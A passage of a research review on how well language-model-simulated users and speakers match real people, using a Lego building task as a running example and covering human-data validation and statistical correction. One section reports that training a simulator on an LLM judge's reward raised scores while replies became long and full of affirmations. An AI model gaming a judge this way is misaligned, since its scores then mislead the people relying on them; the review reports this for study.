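*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to the Lego task, in which a model writes the words of everyone in a group. The researchers took 300 passages from real meetings and debates. For each passage, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 received a summary and the previous 30 turns, then wrote the next 30. Another model, o4-mini, searched both the real and the simulated turns for ten behaviours, including misunderstandings, interruptions, repetition, evasive answers and going off topic.

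When asked only to write a human-like conversation, the models produced far fewer of these behaviours than people did. When Kamoi and colleagues listed the behaviours and asked the models to include them about as often as in the preceding conversation, the models used them too often. Training on human conversations mainly produced too much repetition and redundant information.

Zhou and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. They gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their own findings about real customers and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the error in success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29. In a study of cooperativeness, neither condition may resemble ordinary human talk, because the default speakers are smoother than people and the deliberately difficult ones are more difficult than people.

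These findings are more convincing for interruptions and repetition than for misunderstandings, which would matter most to a Builder. Five people checked 36 of the conversations. They agreed well on interruptions, with a correlation of 0.73 between one person's counts and those of the others, but for misunderstandings the correlation was 0.001. The judge was also poorly calibrated for some behaviours, finding 42 turns with unclear intent where the human annotators found about ten on average.

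The categories also don't match Grice's maxims very well. One example of unnecessary repetition is asking "So you will bring the documents, right?" after somebody has offered to bring them. Group 3's Builder similarly asked "So this is green?", and those checks helped uncover the disagreement about colours. An interruption can also be cooperative if it stops the Builder from making a mistake. A simulator that repeats and interrupts too little may therefore lack some of the ways people help each other.

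### People who leave

Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Robotic?*, tested whether language models could simulate a single human turn. They gave the models a person's first message from a real chatbot conversation and the chatbot's reply. The models had to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would have left the conversation. The main experiment used nine open-weight models from 2024, 46 prompts and 2,000 English conversations.

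The models' messages correlated only weakly with the real ones on 21 measures, including length, politeness and topic. Predicting what a particular stranger will write next is hard for people too. Twelve of the researchers tried the same task and did no better than the models on vocabulary, meaning or style, although they matched grammar better.

The models were clearly worse at ending conversations. In 62% of the real conversations, the person stopped after the chatbot's first reply, but the models continued 87% to 99% of the time, about equally often whether or not the real person had stopped. Ivey and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of real endings a model predicted with the share of its predicted endings that were real. The models scored from 0.02 to 0.21, and the human annotators scored 0.60. A coin toss would score 0.55. The rates of continuing are better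 evidence than these scores because F1 rewards predicting endings often, and always predicting an ending would score about 0.77.

Losing interest matters even more when the outcome is a purchase. Chen used 2,790 conversations between a sales chatbot and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in payment. At three points in a conversation, a model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

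In an analysis of 374 conversations, the simulated messages were 0.09 points too keen for customers who later bought and 0.40 points too keen for those who didn't. Among the non-buyers, 25% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 14% of simulated ones. Chen argues that studies with assigned goals can't detect this problem, because a participant told to book a flight never really decides against it.

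The gap between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence of a flaw in the simulator than it looks, because even a perfect simulator would produce this gap. Suppose that, after the same history, half of customers send an interested message (3 on the scale) and half a resisting one (0), and that 60% of the first group and 20% of the second later buy. A perfect simulator, which is given the history but not the outcome, would also produce half of each, for an average of 1.5. The real average is 2.25 for customers who later buy and 1 for those who don't, so the simulator would look 0.75 points too reluctant for buyers and 0.5 points too keen for non-buyers.

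With a perfect simulator, these errors balance out across all customers. In Chen's main result both errors are positive, so the simulated customers really were too keen. But once Chen's prompt allowed them to be bored or impatient, the remaining errors went in opposite directions, as they would with a good simulator on this test. So the prompt may have worked better than Chen concludes.

Chen also found that, after a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. This comparison seems to avoid the problem of sorting customers by what they later did. A researcher who relied on the simulated customers would greatly overestimate how well pitching works.

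Participants in the Lego task attended a single paid session and had no purchase to decide on, so they had less reason to leave than a customer does. But a human Director could still lose interest after finishing one wall, or stop correcting a Builder who keeps making mistakes, while a simulated Director may carry on.

### Why SimulatorArena is more encouraging

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They collected 909 conversations in which people worked on a maths problem or wrote a document with one of nine AI assistants, then rated it. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

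Simulated ratings based on a basic description of the user had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a detailed profile of the user's writing style and their knowledge or preferences raised these correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as the human evaluation.

This doesn't contradict the other studies, because Dou and colleagues use an easier test. They measure rank correlation, which stays the same if every simulated rating is two points too high. Simulated users can therefore be too polite and too easily pleased and still rate the better assistant higher.

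Their main result also averages over many conversations, with about 17 in each of 27 combinations of an assistant and a difficulty level or document type. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 85% of the time. No simulator could predict all of this variation, but much of it averages out.

The assistants also differed considerably. In the document task, people rated all of them about equally except for the two small Phi-3 models, which they rated lower, so much of the correlation there may come from those two. The 0.77 correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 27 combinations. If these were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.89.

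The profiles are a more serious concern because they come from the same human conversations that the simulator is supposed to match. A profile might describe a student as struggling with a concept when the assistant actually explained it badly. The simulated student then struggles with that assistant too. Labels that depend on how the conversation went could therefore make the simulator look better at judging assistants than it would be with a new assistant.

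Even so, I'd take the result as decent evidence that simulated listeners can preserve large differences between the systems talking to them.

In the Lego task, tests with a simulated Builder might correctly rank a very good Director above a very bad one, even if the success rates differed from those with a human Builder.

### What patience and compliance do to the comparison

Simulators seem to understate the harm of padding, which bores people but not models. They may not understate the harm of other uncooperative speech, even if simulated speakers are too cooperative.

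The bias could easily go the other way for vague speech. A person who hears "The long" can ask which one, but a compliant Builder that tends to act rather than ask has to guess, so vagueness hurts its performance more. The same may be true of false speech. Most people would start to doubt a Director that had been wrong twice, but the Builder in the Qwen-32B game showed no sign of doing so.

Removing one detail from a simulated speaker's complete, polite 40-word instruction leaves the Builder plenty to work with, but removing one from a person's four-word utterance may leave nothing. Both changes could count as breaking the maxim of Quantity, so a researcher would be comparing a small loss of information in the simulator with a large one in the human dialogue.

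### Small differences over many turns

Ivey et al. and Chen tested single simulated turns that followed a real conversation history, so their results don't show how errors build up when a simulator continues from its own earlier turns.

Suppose that a simulator is very good. After any given history, we can match its next turn with a human one so that the two are identical except with probability $\varepsilon$. If a simulated and a human conversation start in the same place, the chance that they are still identical after $T$ turns is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. The chance that they differ somewhere is therefore at most

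$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and 20 turns, this is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. Over 190 turns, the number of utterances in an average human Lego session, it is 98%.

The same figure limits the error in any success rate, since conversations that never diverge have the same outcome. With a 2% chance of divergence per turn, a simulator's success rate could be wrong by up to 33 percentage points after 20 turns. A comparison of clear and vague Directors could be wrong by up to twice that if the two errors went in opposite directions. The chance of divergence would have to be below about 0.26% per turn to guarantee that each success rate is within five points.

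These are worst cases, because many differences don't matter, such as "yes" instead of "yeah", and conversations that diverge can later converge. If, on each turn, 2% of matched pairs with the same board diverge and 20% of those with different boards return to the same one, only about 9% have different boards after 20 turns. If none returned, 33% would. Repair therefore keeps errors from accumulating, which is one more reason to worry about a simulator whose Builder never asks questions.

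Current simulators diverge from people by far more than 2%. The difference in short messages alone means that at least 28% of GPT-4o's turns have no human counterpart in a one-to-one matching. If the same were true after every history, nearly all 20-turn conversations would differ. Yet GPT-4o's success rates in the customer service tasks were off by only about ten points on average, not much more than the difference between groups of people. So the formula shows that good single turns don't guarantee good conversations, but it can't predict how bad the conversations will be, which researchers can only measure by running them to the end.

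### Wrong levels and right contrasts

A study of cooperativeness doesn't necessarily need the right success rates. It needs the right difference between them. A level is the value of an outcome under one condition, such as the success rate with clear Directors, and a contrast is the difference between its values under two. Here are some invented results:

| | Clear Directors | Vague Directors | Contrast |
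|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Simulator A | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Simulator B | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Simulator C | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Simulator A is off by 30 points in both conditions but gets the contrast between them right. Simulator B is exactly right about clear Directors but badly understates the harm of vagueness. Simulator C has the right average over the two conditions but shows no difference between them. A simulator that gets both levels right must also get the contrast right, but one correct level or a correct average doesn't guarantee that.

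Write $H_1$ and $H_0$ for the human success rates with clear and vague Directors, and $S_1$ and $S_0$ for the simulated ones. The error in the contrast is

$$(S_1-H_1)-(S_0-H_0),$$

so errors cancel only if they are the same in both conditions. This might happen if a simulated Builder sometimes drops a block in the wrong place regardless of what it hears. It is unlikely if the Builder is too compliant, because people and compliant models differ most when an instruction is bad. With a clear and correct instruction, both just place the block.

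Even Simulator A matches the human contrast only in percentage points. Vagueness raises the failure rate by 20 points in both cases, but that triples the rate among people, from 10% to 30%, and increases it by half in the simulator, from 40% to 60%. There is also little room for a contrast among the human groups, nearly all of which succeeded, or among CRAFT teams without the tool for testing moves, which made little progress.

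Existing simulators have had mixed success at reproducing differences between conditions. Three of the four simulators in Huang's study of pushback roughly reproduced the difference between challenged and endorsed users, but the simulated Othello players reversed the effect of thinking aloud.

Testing whether a simulator reproduces the contrast between clear and vague speakers requires comparing both conditions with people, but the Lego recordings contain only one, because nobody asked those Directors to be vague. If the clear condition in the table stands for how people normally talk, Simulator A would fail a check against the recordings even though it has the right contrast, and Simulator B would pass even though it doesn't.

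## Testing and correcting a simulator with human data

The Lego recordings contain only one condition, so they can't show whether a simulator reacts to unusual speech as people do. A dataset with people in both conditions makes that test possible, especially if the simulator must predict one condition without training on it.

### Shoppers with a helpful or an unhelpful assistant

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected data of this kind at Google. Paid participants shopped for clothes by typing to an AI assistant, which replied in words and showed up to 12 products at a time. Each participant had four tasks, such as finding shoes. The system randomly assigned about 80% of tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to an unhelpful one.

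Meshi and colleagues prompted the unhelpful assistant to misread a keyword slightly, dwell on whatever mattered least to the customer, return to questions already answered and add fun facts. In one conversation, the customer asked for black heels for a wedding, and the assistant brought up cultures in which brides wear black shoes. This assistant mostly broke Grice's maxims of Relation and Manner, so the study is close to an experiment on cooperativeness, with the customer in the Builder's position. But Meshi and colleagues also made the assistant's product search worse, so they can't separate the effect of what it said from the effect of what it recommended.

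The dataset contains 4,146 conversations with 897 people. After each conversation, participants reviewed the turns and marked how they had felt. The rate of reported frustration was 0.16 with the unhelpful assistant and 0.06 with the helpful one, while the rate of reported satisfaction was 0.23 with the unhelpful assistant and 0.38 with the helpful one. Participants accepted recommendations from the unhelpful assistant 10.8% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

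Randomly assigning tasks, rather than people, to the assistants adds a small complication. If each participant does four tasks, about 59% would use both assistants, and someone who has just used the helpful one may be more annoyed by the other.

Meshi and colleagues tested three simulated customers based on Google's Gemini models. The prompted simulator had only written instructions, which included a reminder that real users are usually brief. The example-based simulator also received three similar human conversations at every turn. The fine-tuned simulator was further trained on the human conversations. Each simulator held 300 conversations with each assistant.

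Meshi and colleagues compared simulated and human customers on 11 features, such as the number of turns and how often customers stated a preference. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With the helpful assistant, the statistic for the number of turns was 0.79 for the prompted simulator, 0.62 for the fine-tuned one and 0.34 for the example-based one. Two random groups of human conversations differed by 0.03.

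They also trained a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99% of the time. It gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human, whichever simulator had produced them. Even a simple classifier using only words and pairs of words reached 92% accuracy.

Meshi and colleagues use what they call counterfactual validation to test whether simulators react to a change in the assistant as people do. They gave the example-based and fine-tuned simulators only human conversations with the helpful assistant, then had them talk to the unhelpful one. Both simulators expressed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had done. In Google's shorter account of the work, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe the prompted simulator as "unnaturally polite and patient" with the unhelpful assistant.

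The table gives the distance from human customers of the unhelpful assistant, so lower is better:

| Feature | Prompted | Example-based | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Words written by the customer | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Turns with a question | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Stating a preference | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
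| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The fine-tuned simulator came closer to people than the example-based one on eight of the 11 features. (This result comes from the paper's table; its text states the reverse.) Both did much better than the prompted simulator, although the classifier had told all three apart from people equally easily. So a simulated customer can react to bad service roughly as people do, even if it is easy to recognise as a machine.

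I wouldn't put much weight on the order of the best two simulators. A fine-tuned simulator trained on conversations with both assistants did worse with the unhelpful one, on eight features, than the simulator that hadn't been trained on conversations with that assistant. More relevant data should have helped, so the details of a training run may matter as much as the method.

These distances also show only how close simulated customers were to human ones under the new condition, not whether they had changed by the right amount. The comparison of frustration, unlike those of word and turn counts, depends on a language model's judgment. The model's ratings of individual conversations had a correlation of only 0.17 with customers' own reports, and ratings by human outsiders did no better, at 0.12. The model's ratings also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants, perhaps because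 its input included the assistant's unhelpful messages as well as the customer's replies.

### New assistants with different styles

Tennenholtz and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *ConvApparel*, extended that dataset with assistants that had different personalities. They trained simulated shoppers on human conversations with nine assistants and tested them on four others. These four included a wordy "domain expert" and a very terse "efficient matchmaker", and contrasts can be calculated from the results for these two.

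The standard simulator works from a fixed description drawn from a whole conversation, and the others use one or both of the remedies described earlier. "Refining" in the table means that the shopper gradually adjusts a request over several turns:

| Shoppers | Words per turn, expert → matchmaker | Refining, expert → matchmaker | Change in refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.0 → 11.7 | 31.7% → 41.3% | +9.6 points |
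| Standard simulator | 8.8 → 25.4 | 12.5% → 8.8% | −3.7 points |
| Knows the assistant's instructions | 10.5 → 13.2 | 25.0% → 32.6% | +7.6 points |
| Updates its state | 11.2 → 14.1 | 22.3% → 24.8% | +2.5 points |
| Does both | 12.1 → 11.8 | 31.2% → 40.9% | +9.7 points |

People wrote about as much to both assistants, but the standard simulator wrote nearly three times as much to the matchmaker. It also got the direction of the change in refining wrong. The simulator with both improvements reproduced both contrasts almost exactly, the best result of this kind in the literature covered here.

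Giving a simulator the assistant's instructions is a problem for studying cooperative speech, because no human shopper had that information. If a simulated Builder is given its Director's instructions to be vague, it may react to the instructions instead of the vagueness. The version that only updates its state avoids this, but it captured just a quarter of the human change in refining. Tennenholtz and colleagues also had the simulators talk to a model trained to imitate the assistants, not the assistants themselves. They measured style and behaviour, but not whether shoppers found what they wanted.

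Another check requires no human participants, although it can only reveal a problem, not rule one out. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) recommends asking simulated people about something the experiment couldn't have affected. For example, a researcher could send a simulated Builder either a clear or a vague message and then ask how often it played with Lego as a child. If the answers differ between conditions, the message has changed who the model is pretending to be, which is the problem Gui and Toubia found with simulated shoppers. *The Illusion of Intervention* reports such shifts in both surveys and longer conversations. Specifying the relevant traits in advance reduced them substantially.

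### Training a model to say what people say

Simulated speakers differ from real ones partly because companies train language models to be helpful assistants, and most people don't talk like assistants. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compares two ways of retraining a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict a person's next remark, using about 11,000 everyday conversations written by people.

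In one method, a language model judge rewarded replies that had the same meaning as the human reply and included all of its information. The other method directly increased the probability the simulator gave to the person's exact words. Gandhi and colleagues tried each method with and without having the simulator reason before it replied.

Combining reasoning with the second method takes some mathematics, because many different lines of reasoning could precede the same reply. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is what the person said next and $z$ is the model's reasoning, then

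$$\log p(y\mid x)\;\geq\;E_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big].$$

Computing the left side would require summing over every possible $z$, but the right side can be estimated from samples of the model's reasoning. The right side is a lower bound on the left, so increasing it raises the minimum value the left can take. In practice, the model learns to generate reasoning that makes the real reply more probable.

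Here are the results on held-out conversations. The last column shows how often human judges preferred the model's reply to the real one, so 50% would mean that they had no preference overall:

| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Exact words | −1.72 | 47.25% |
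| Exact words, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the replies became less human. The models learned to write long, accommodating replies full of affirmations and extra details. The same could happen with a Director. If the real message was "The long", a simulated "Great question! Please take the long yellow block" contains everything in the original and would probably score well, although hardly anyone at the table would say it.

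The increase from −1.72 to −1.24 is substantial, raising the typical probability of each token from about 18% to 29%. It is less certain whether people would notice, because the preference gap of 2.5 percentage points comes from 100 samples and is well within the margin of error.

Choosing a different starting model may also help. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that models fit human utterances better before instruction training than after it. Models without this training are also more varied, but they sometimes wander off the subject. Kang and colleagues therefore had one write several candidate replies and an instruction-trained model pick one without editing it. This method might suit a simulated Builder better than a simulated Director, since a model that doesn't follow instructions is hard to make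 vague on request.

Both studies are fixed-context evaluations, so neither tests how a simulator responds to changed behaviour. A model could do very well on them by learning how people respond to ordinary speakers, without being tested on unusual ones.

### Describing a particular person

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, improved the description of the user given to the simulator, without changing the simulator itself. They trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to read a conversation and write two short texts, one about what the user wanted and one about how the user behaved. A simulator used these texts to hold a new conversation, which a judge compared with the original. The judge's comments on what had gone wrong were used to improve the description, and UserRepGen-4B learned to write the improved version on the first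 attempt.

On 700 conversations, simulated users given the trained model's descriptions scored 4.95 out of 10 for fidelity, compared with 3.41 before training and 3.90 with descriptions by the much larger GPT-5.5. Revising a description ten times with fresh comments scored 6.10. The trained model's descriptions were more specific. For example, it might write that a person adds requirements one at a time instead of giving them all at the start, rather than call the person "goal-oriented".

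Like the profiles in *SimulatorArena*, such a description may partly reflect what the assistant did, since the person may have added requirements only after the assistant misunderstood. Mehri and colleagues partly guard against this with a second test, on 147 people who had at least two conversations each. They described a person's behaviour in one conversation and used that description to simulate another. This worked modestly better than using a description of a different person, but much worse than using a description of the conversation being simulated.

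The study tests new tasks but not deliberately changed assistants. It also raises a privacy problem, because GPT-5.4 mini could use a description of someone's behaviour to pick out that person's other conversation from four candidates 51% of the time. It was right 44% of the time when given the full conversations, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) has a target closer to what a study of cooperativeness needs. Its simulated users should succeed and fail with an assistant about as often as real users of the same assistant, and in the same ways. On a customer service benchmark, they did this better than other persona-based simulators. Matching success rates with one assistant doesn't show that a simulator reproduces the difference between two assistants, so a researcher would have to repeat the comparison with a second assistant to check that.

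### Changing a conversation while people are having it

The most direct way to find out how people react to different speech is to change what they hear. In *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) ran two experiments with 63 pairs of strangers, in which one person told the other about a close call of their own. They changed what the storytellers heard by giving some listeners a task that distracted them from the content of the story.

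Distracted listeners nodded and said "mhm" less often, and they especially cut back on reactions that fit the story, such as wincing at the right moment. The narrators then told their stories significantly worse, particularly at what should have been the dramatic ending. Because the experimenters had caused the distraction, they could tell that it made the storytelling worse, whereas a recording of a bored listener and a badly told story couldn't have shown which caused which.

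This matters for simulators because it shows how a listener can lower the quality of what a speaker says. If a simulated Builder gives less feedback than a person would, human Directors might explain things worse to it, and an experimenter could wrongly blame the Directors. Studying feedback face to face also takes a lot of work. For *The Distracted Ear*, Boudin, Rauzy and colleagues recorded 30 pairs with either normal or distracted listeners, producing about 16 hours of material, including free conversation afterwards.

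Text chat allows much finer changes. DiET, short for Dialogue Experimental Toolkit, is a free chat program that sends every message through a server before anyone else sees it. A researcher can program the server to look for certain words and respond to them. According to DiET's *Programming the chattool*, the server can block a message, replace or add text, or send a message that no participant wrote. *A Dialogue Experimentation Toolkit* presents this as an alternative to the older methods of analysing existing recordings and hiring an actor to play one of the speakers. An actor can be vague throughout a conversation, but can't easily leave out one word in a random half of messages without changing anything else.

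Howes, Healey and Mills used live chat to study how people deal with utterances split between two speakers. While groups worked on a task, the experimenters split some messages so that the two halves seemed to come from different people. People took longer to respond when the second half appeared under the wrong name. Editing a transcript would not reveal this delay, because it occurs only when someone reads the altered message and has to answer it.

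The same method would work for the Lego task. The Directors and the Builder would sit in separate rooms and chat through the server, which would remove the word "large" or "small" from some of the Directors' messages. There are two main ways to do it:

- Assign whole groups to clear or edited messages. This measures the effect on the finished structure, but each group provides only one result.
- Choose messages at random within a game. This provides many results per group, but they mostly concern the Builder's next move, since later moves may depend on several earlier edits.

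The first design needs many people. If 90% of groups succeed with clear messages and 80% with edited ones, an experiment needs about 196 groups per condition, or nearly 1,600 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The original Lego dataset has 33 groups. If the edited messages lowered success to 70%, 59 groups per condition would be enough.

Such an experiment would leave out pointing and interruptions, as CRAFT does, so it would be a fair test of CRAFT's claims about text but less informative about how people communicate around a table. A Director who sees only the original message may also get annoyed when the Builder asks about the size.

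That annoyance is one of the ethical problems. The server attributes words to people who didn't write them, and others may blame them for mistakes they didn't make. Telling participants exactly which messages will change would spoil the experiment, so researchers would normally get general consent to some alteration and explain the details afterwards. Participants in *ConvApparel* signed consent forms and knew that the assistant was an experimental prototype that might work badly, but they didn't know there were two versions. This seems acceptable when the worst outcome is an annoying search for shoes. It would be wrong to remove details from messages to people in a crisis, however useful the results.

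### Subtracting the simulator's error

Simulations are cheaper than human experiments, so it makes sense to combine the two. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain why it isn't safe to do this by showing that a simulator resembles people in a few cases and then trusting it in others. Even small errors distort a contrast if they differ between conditions. They cite a demonstration in which 90% accurate predictions gave a regression estimate that was off by about 30%, with 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

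In a comparison with 156 published experiments, simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none.

Estimating the simulator's error and subtracting it is safer. Suppose that a simulated Builder receives both a clear and a vague instruction on 2,200 saved boards. The researcher picks 200 of these boards at random and gives the same instructions to people, with one person reading the clear version for each board and another reading the vague one. These are the invented results:

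| | Correct moves, clear | Correct moves, vague | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Builder, other 2,000 boards | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Simulated Builder, 200 matched boards | 85% | 64% | 21 points |
| People, same 200 boards | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

On the matched boards, the simulator overstates the harm of vagueness by nine points. Subtracting this from the large simulation gives $20-9=11$ points. In symbols, with $s$ for simulated contrasts, $h$ for human ones, $N$ for the large set and $n$ for the matched set, the estimate is

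$$\hat\Delta=\bar s_N-(\bar s_n-\bar h_n).$$

The uncertainty is less encouraging. If the simulated contrast varies between boards with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error on the large simulation alone is only 0.9 points, around an answer that is badly wrong. For the human data alone, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88\times0.12+0.76\times0.24}{200}}\approx 0.038,$$

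so the human estimate is 12 points, plus or minus 7.4. If the human and simulated contrasts have a correlation of 0.2 across boards, the margin of error on the corrected estimate of 11 points is also about 7.4. The simulation has contributed almost nothing.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$\hat\Delta=\bar h_n-(\bar s_n-\bar s_N).$$

This is the human result with a small adjustment. On the matched boards, vagueness happened to hurt the simulated Builder a point more than usual, so the formula subtracts a point from the human figure. Any constant error in the simulator cancels out. The simulator helps by predicting on which boards vagueness does more harm than average, and a correlation of 0.2 means it predicts this poorly.

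### How many people a simulator can replace

Prediction-powered inference, the general method behind this correction, limits the damage from poor predictions by giving the adjustment a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\Delta_\lambda=\bar h_n-\lambda(\bar s_n-\bar s_N).$$

With the best weight, and $\rho$ for the correlation between human and simulated contrasts, the estimate is as precise as one from this many human cases:

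$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\dfrac{N}{N+n}}.$$

In the example, the best weight is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 11.5 points. The 200 boards then provide about as much precision as 208 would without the simulator. Matching the precision of 400 boards would require a correlation of about 0.74. Even a simulator that predicted the true effect on every board exactly would fall far short of that correlation here, because whether one person makes one correct move is partly luck.

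Published results are similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective human sample size to at most 11,275. Another application gained up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues also raise the objection that researchers with enough human data to estimate the simulator's error well may not need the simulator.

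*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) gives this a hard test on two vaccination trials, in Sweden and Ghana. The trials involve individual decisions rather than conversations, but they clearly show how a model can learn the levels of an outcome without learning the contrasts between treatments.

In the part of the Swedish trial that the researchers held back for testing, paying people 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Batistoni and colleagues then trained the models on a pilot sample, a fifth of the trial itself. After that, over 80% of the predicted vaccination rates were within the range that sampling error would produce. But models trained only on the pilot predicted that the payment would raise vaccination by 1.6 to 2.8 points,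 close to the 1.6 in the pilot, because they had mostly copied the pilot data, including its sampling error.

Combining the models' predictions with human data increased precision by up to 15% in Sweden, equivalent to adding about 250 participants. A simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines came within three percentage points of that gain. Anyone correcting a Lego simulator should therefore try a similar regression on a few facts about each board, such as its number of blocks, before paying for 2,000 simulated games.

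The Ghanaian trial assigned whole villages to each condition, and its pilot had only ten or eleven villages per condition. One cash payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot, but raised it by 11.2 in the test sample. A small pilot of a Lego experiment that assigns whole groups to each condition could be just as misleading, because ten groups count as ten cases however many utterances they produce.

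### What the correction requires

The correction works only if the matched cases are like the ones in the large simulation. Choosing them at random, rather than picking easy boards to save time, ensures this. The researcher also has to keep the human results for these cases out of the simulator's training data. Otherwise, the simulator may look more accurate on the matched boards than it is elsewhere, which would make the correction too small.

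Participants may also differ from the people the researcher wants to learn about. The recorded Lego players were young on average, and a correction based on similar volunteers might not apply to older workers. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) addresses this with a doubly robust estimator whose weights make the human sample resemble the target population. Weighting doesn't help much if the sample contains nobody like the people in that population, which is the problem of overlap again.

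A simulator that is wrong about the size of an effect may still be right about its direction. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found this in three foreign-policy experiments with individuals and groups, and recommends simulations for choosing which treatments to test on people. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) shows how to use a predicted direction in the human test itself. A standard test with a 5% false positive rate requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If simulations predict that vagueness does harm, a researcher could decide in advance to split the 5% into 4% for harm and 1% for benefit. A harmful effect would then need only 1.75 standard errors, but a beneficial one would need 2.33, making it harder to detect if the prediction is wrong.
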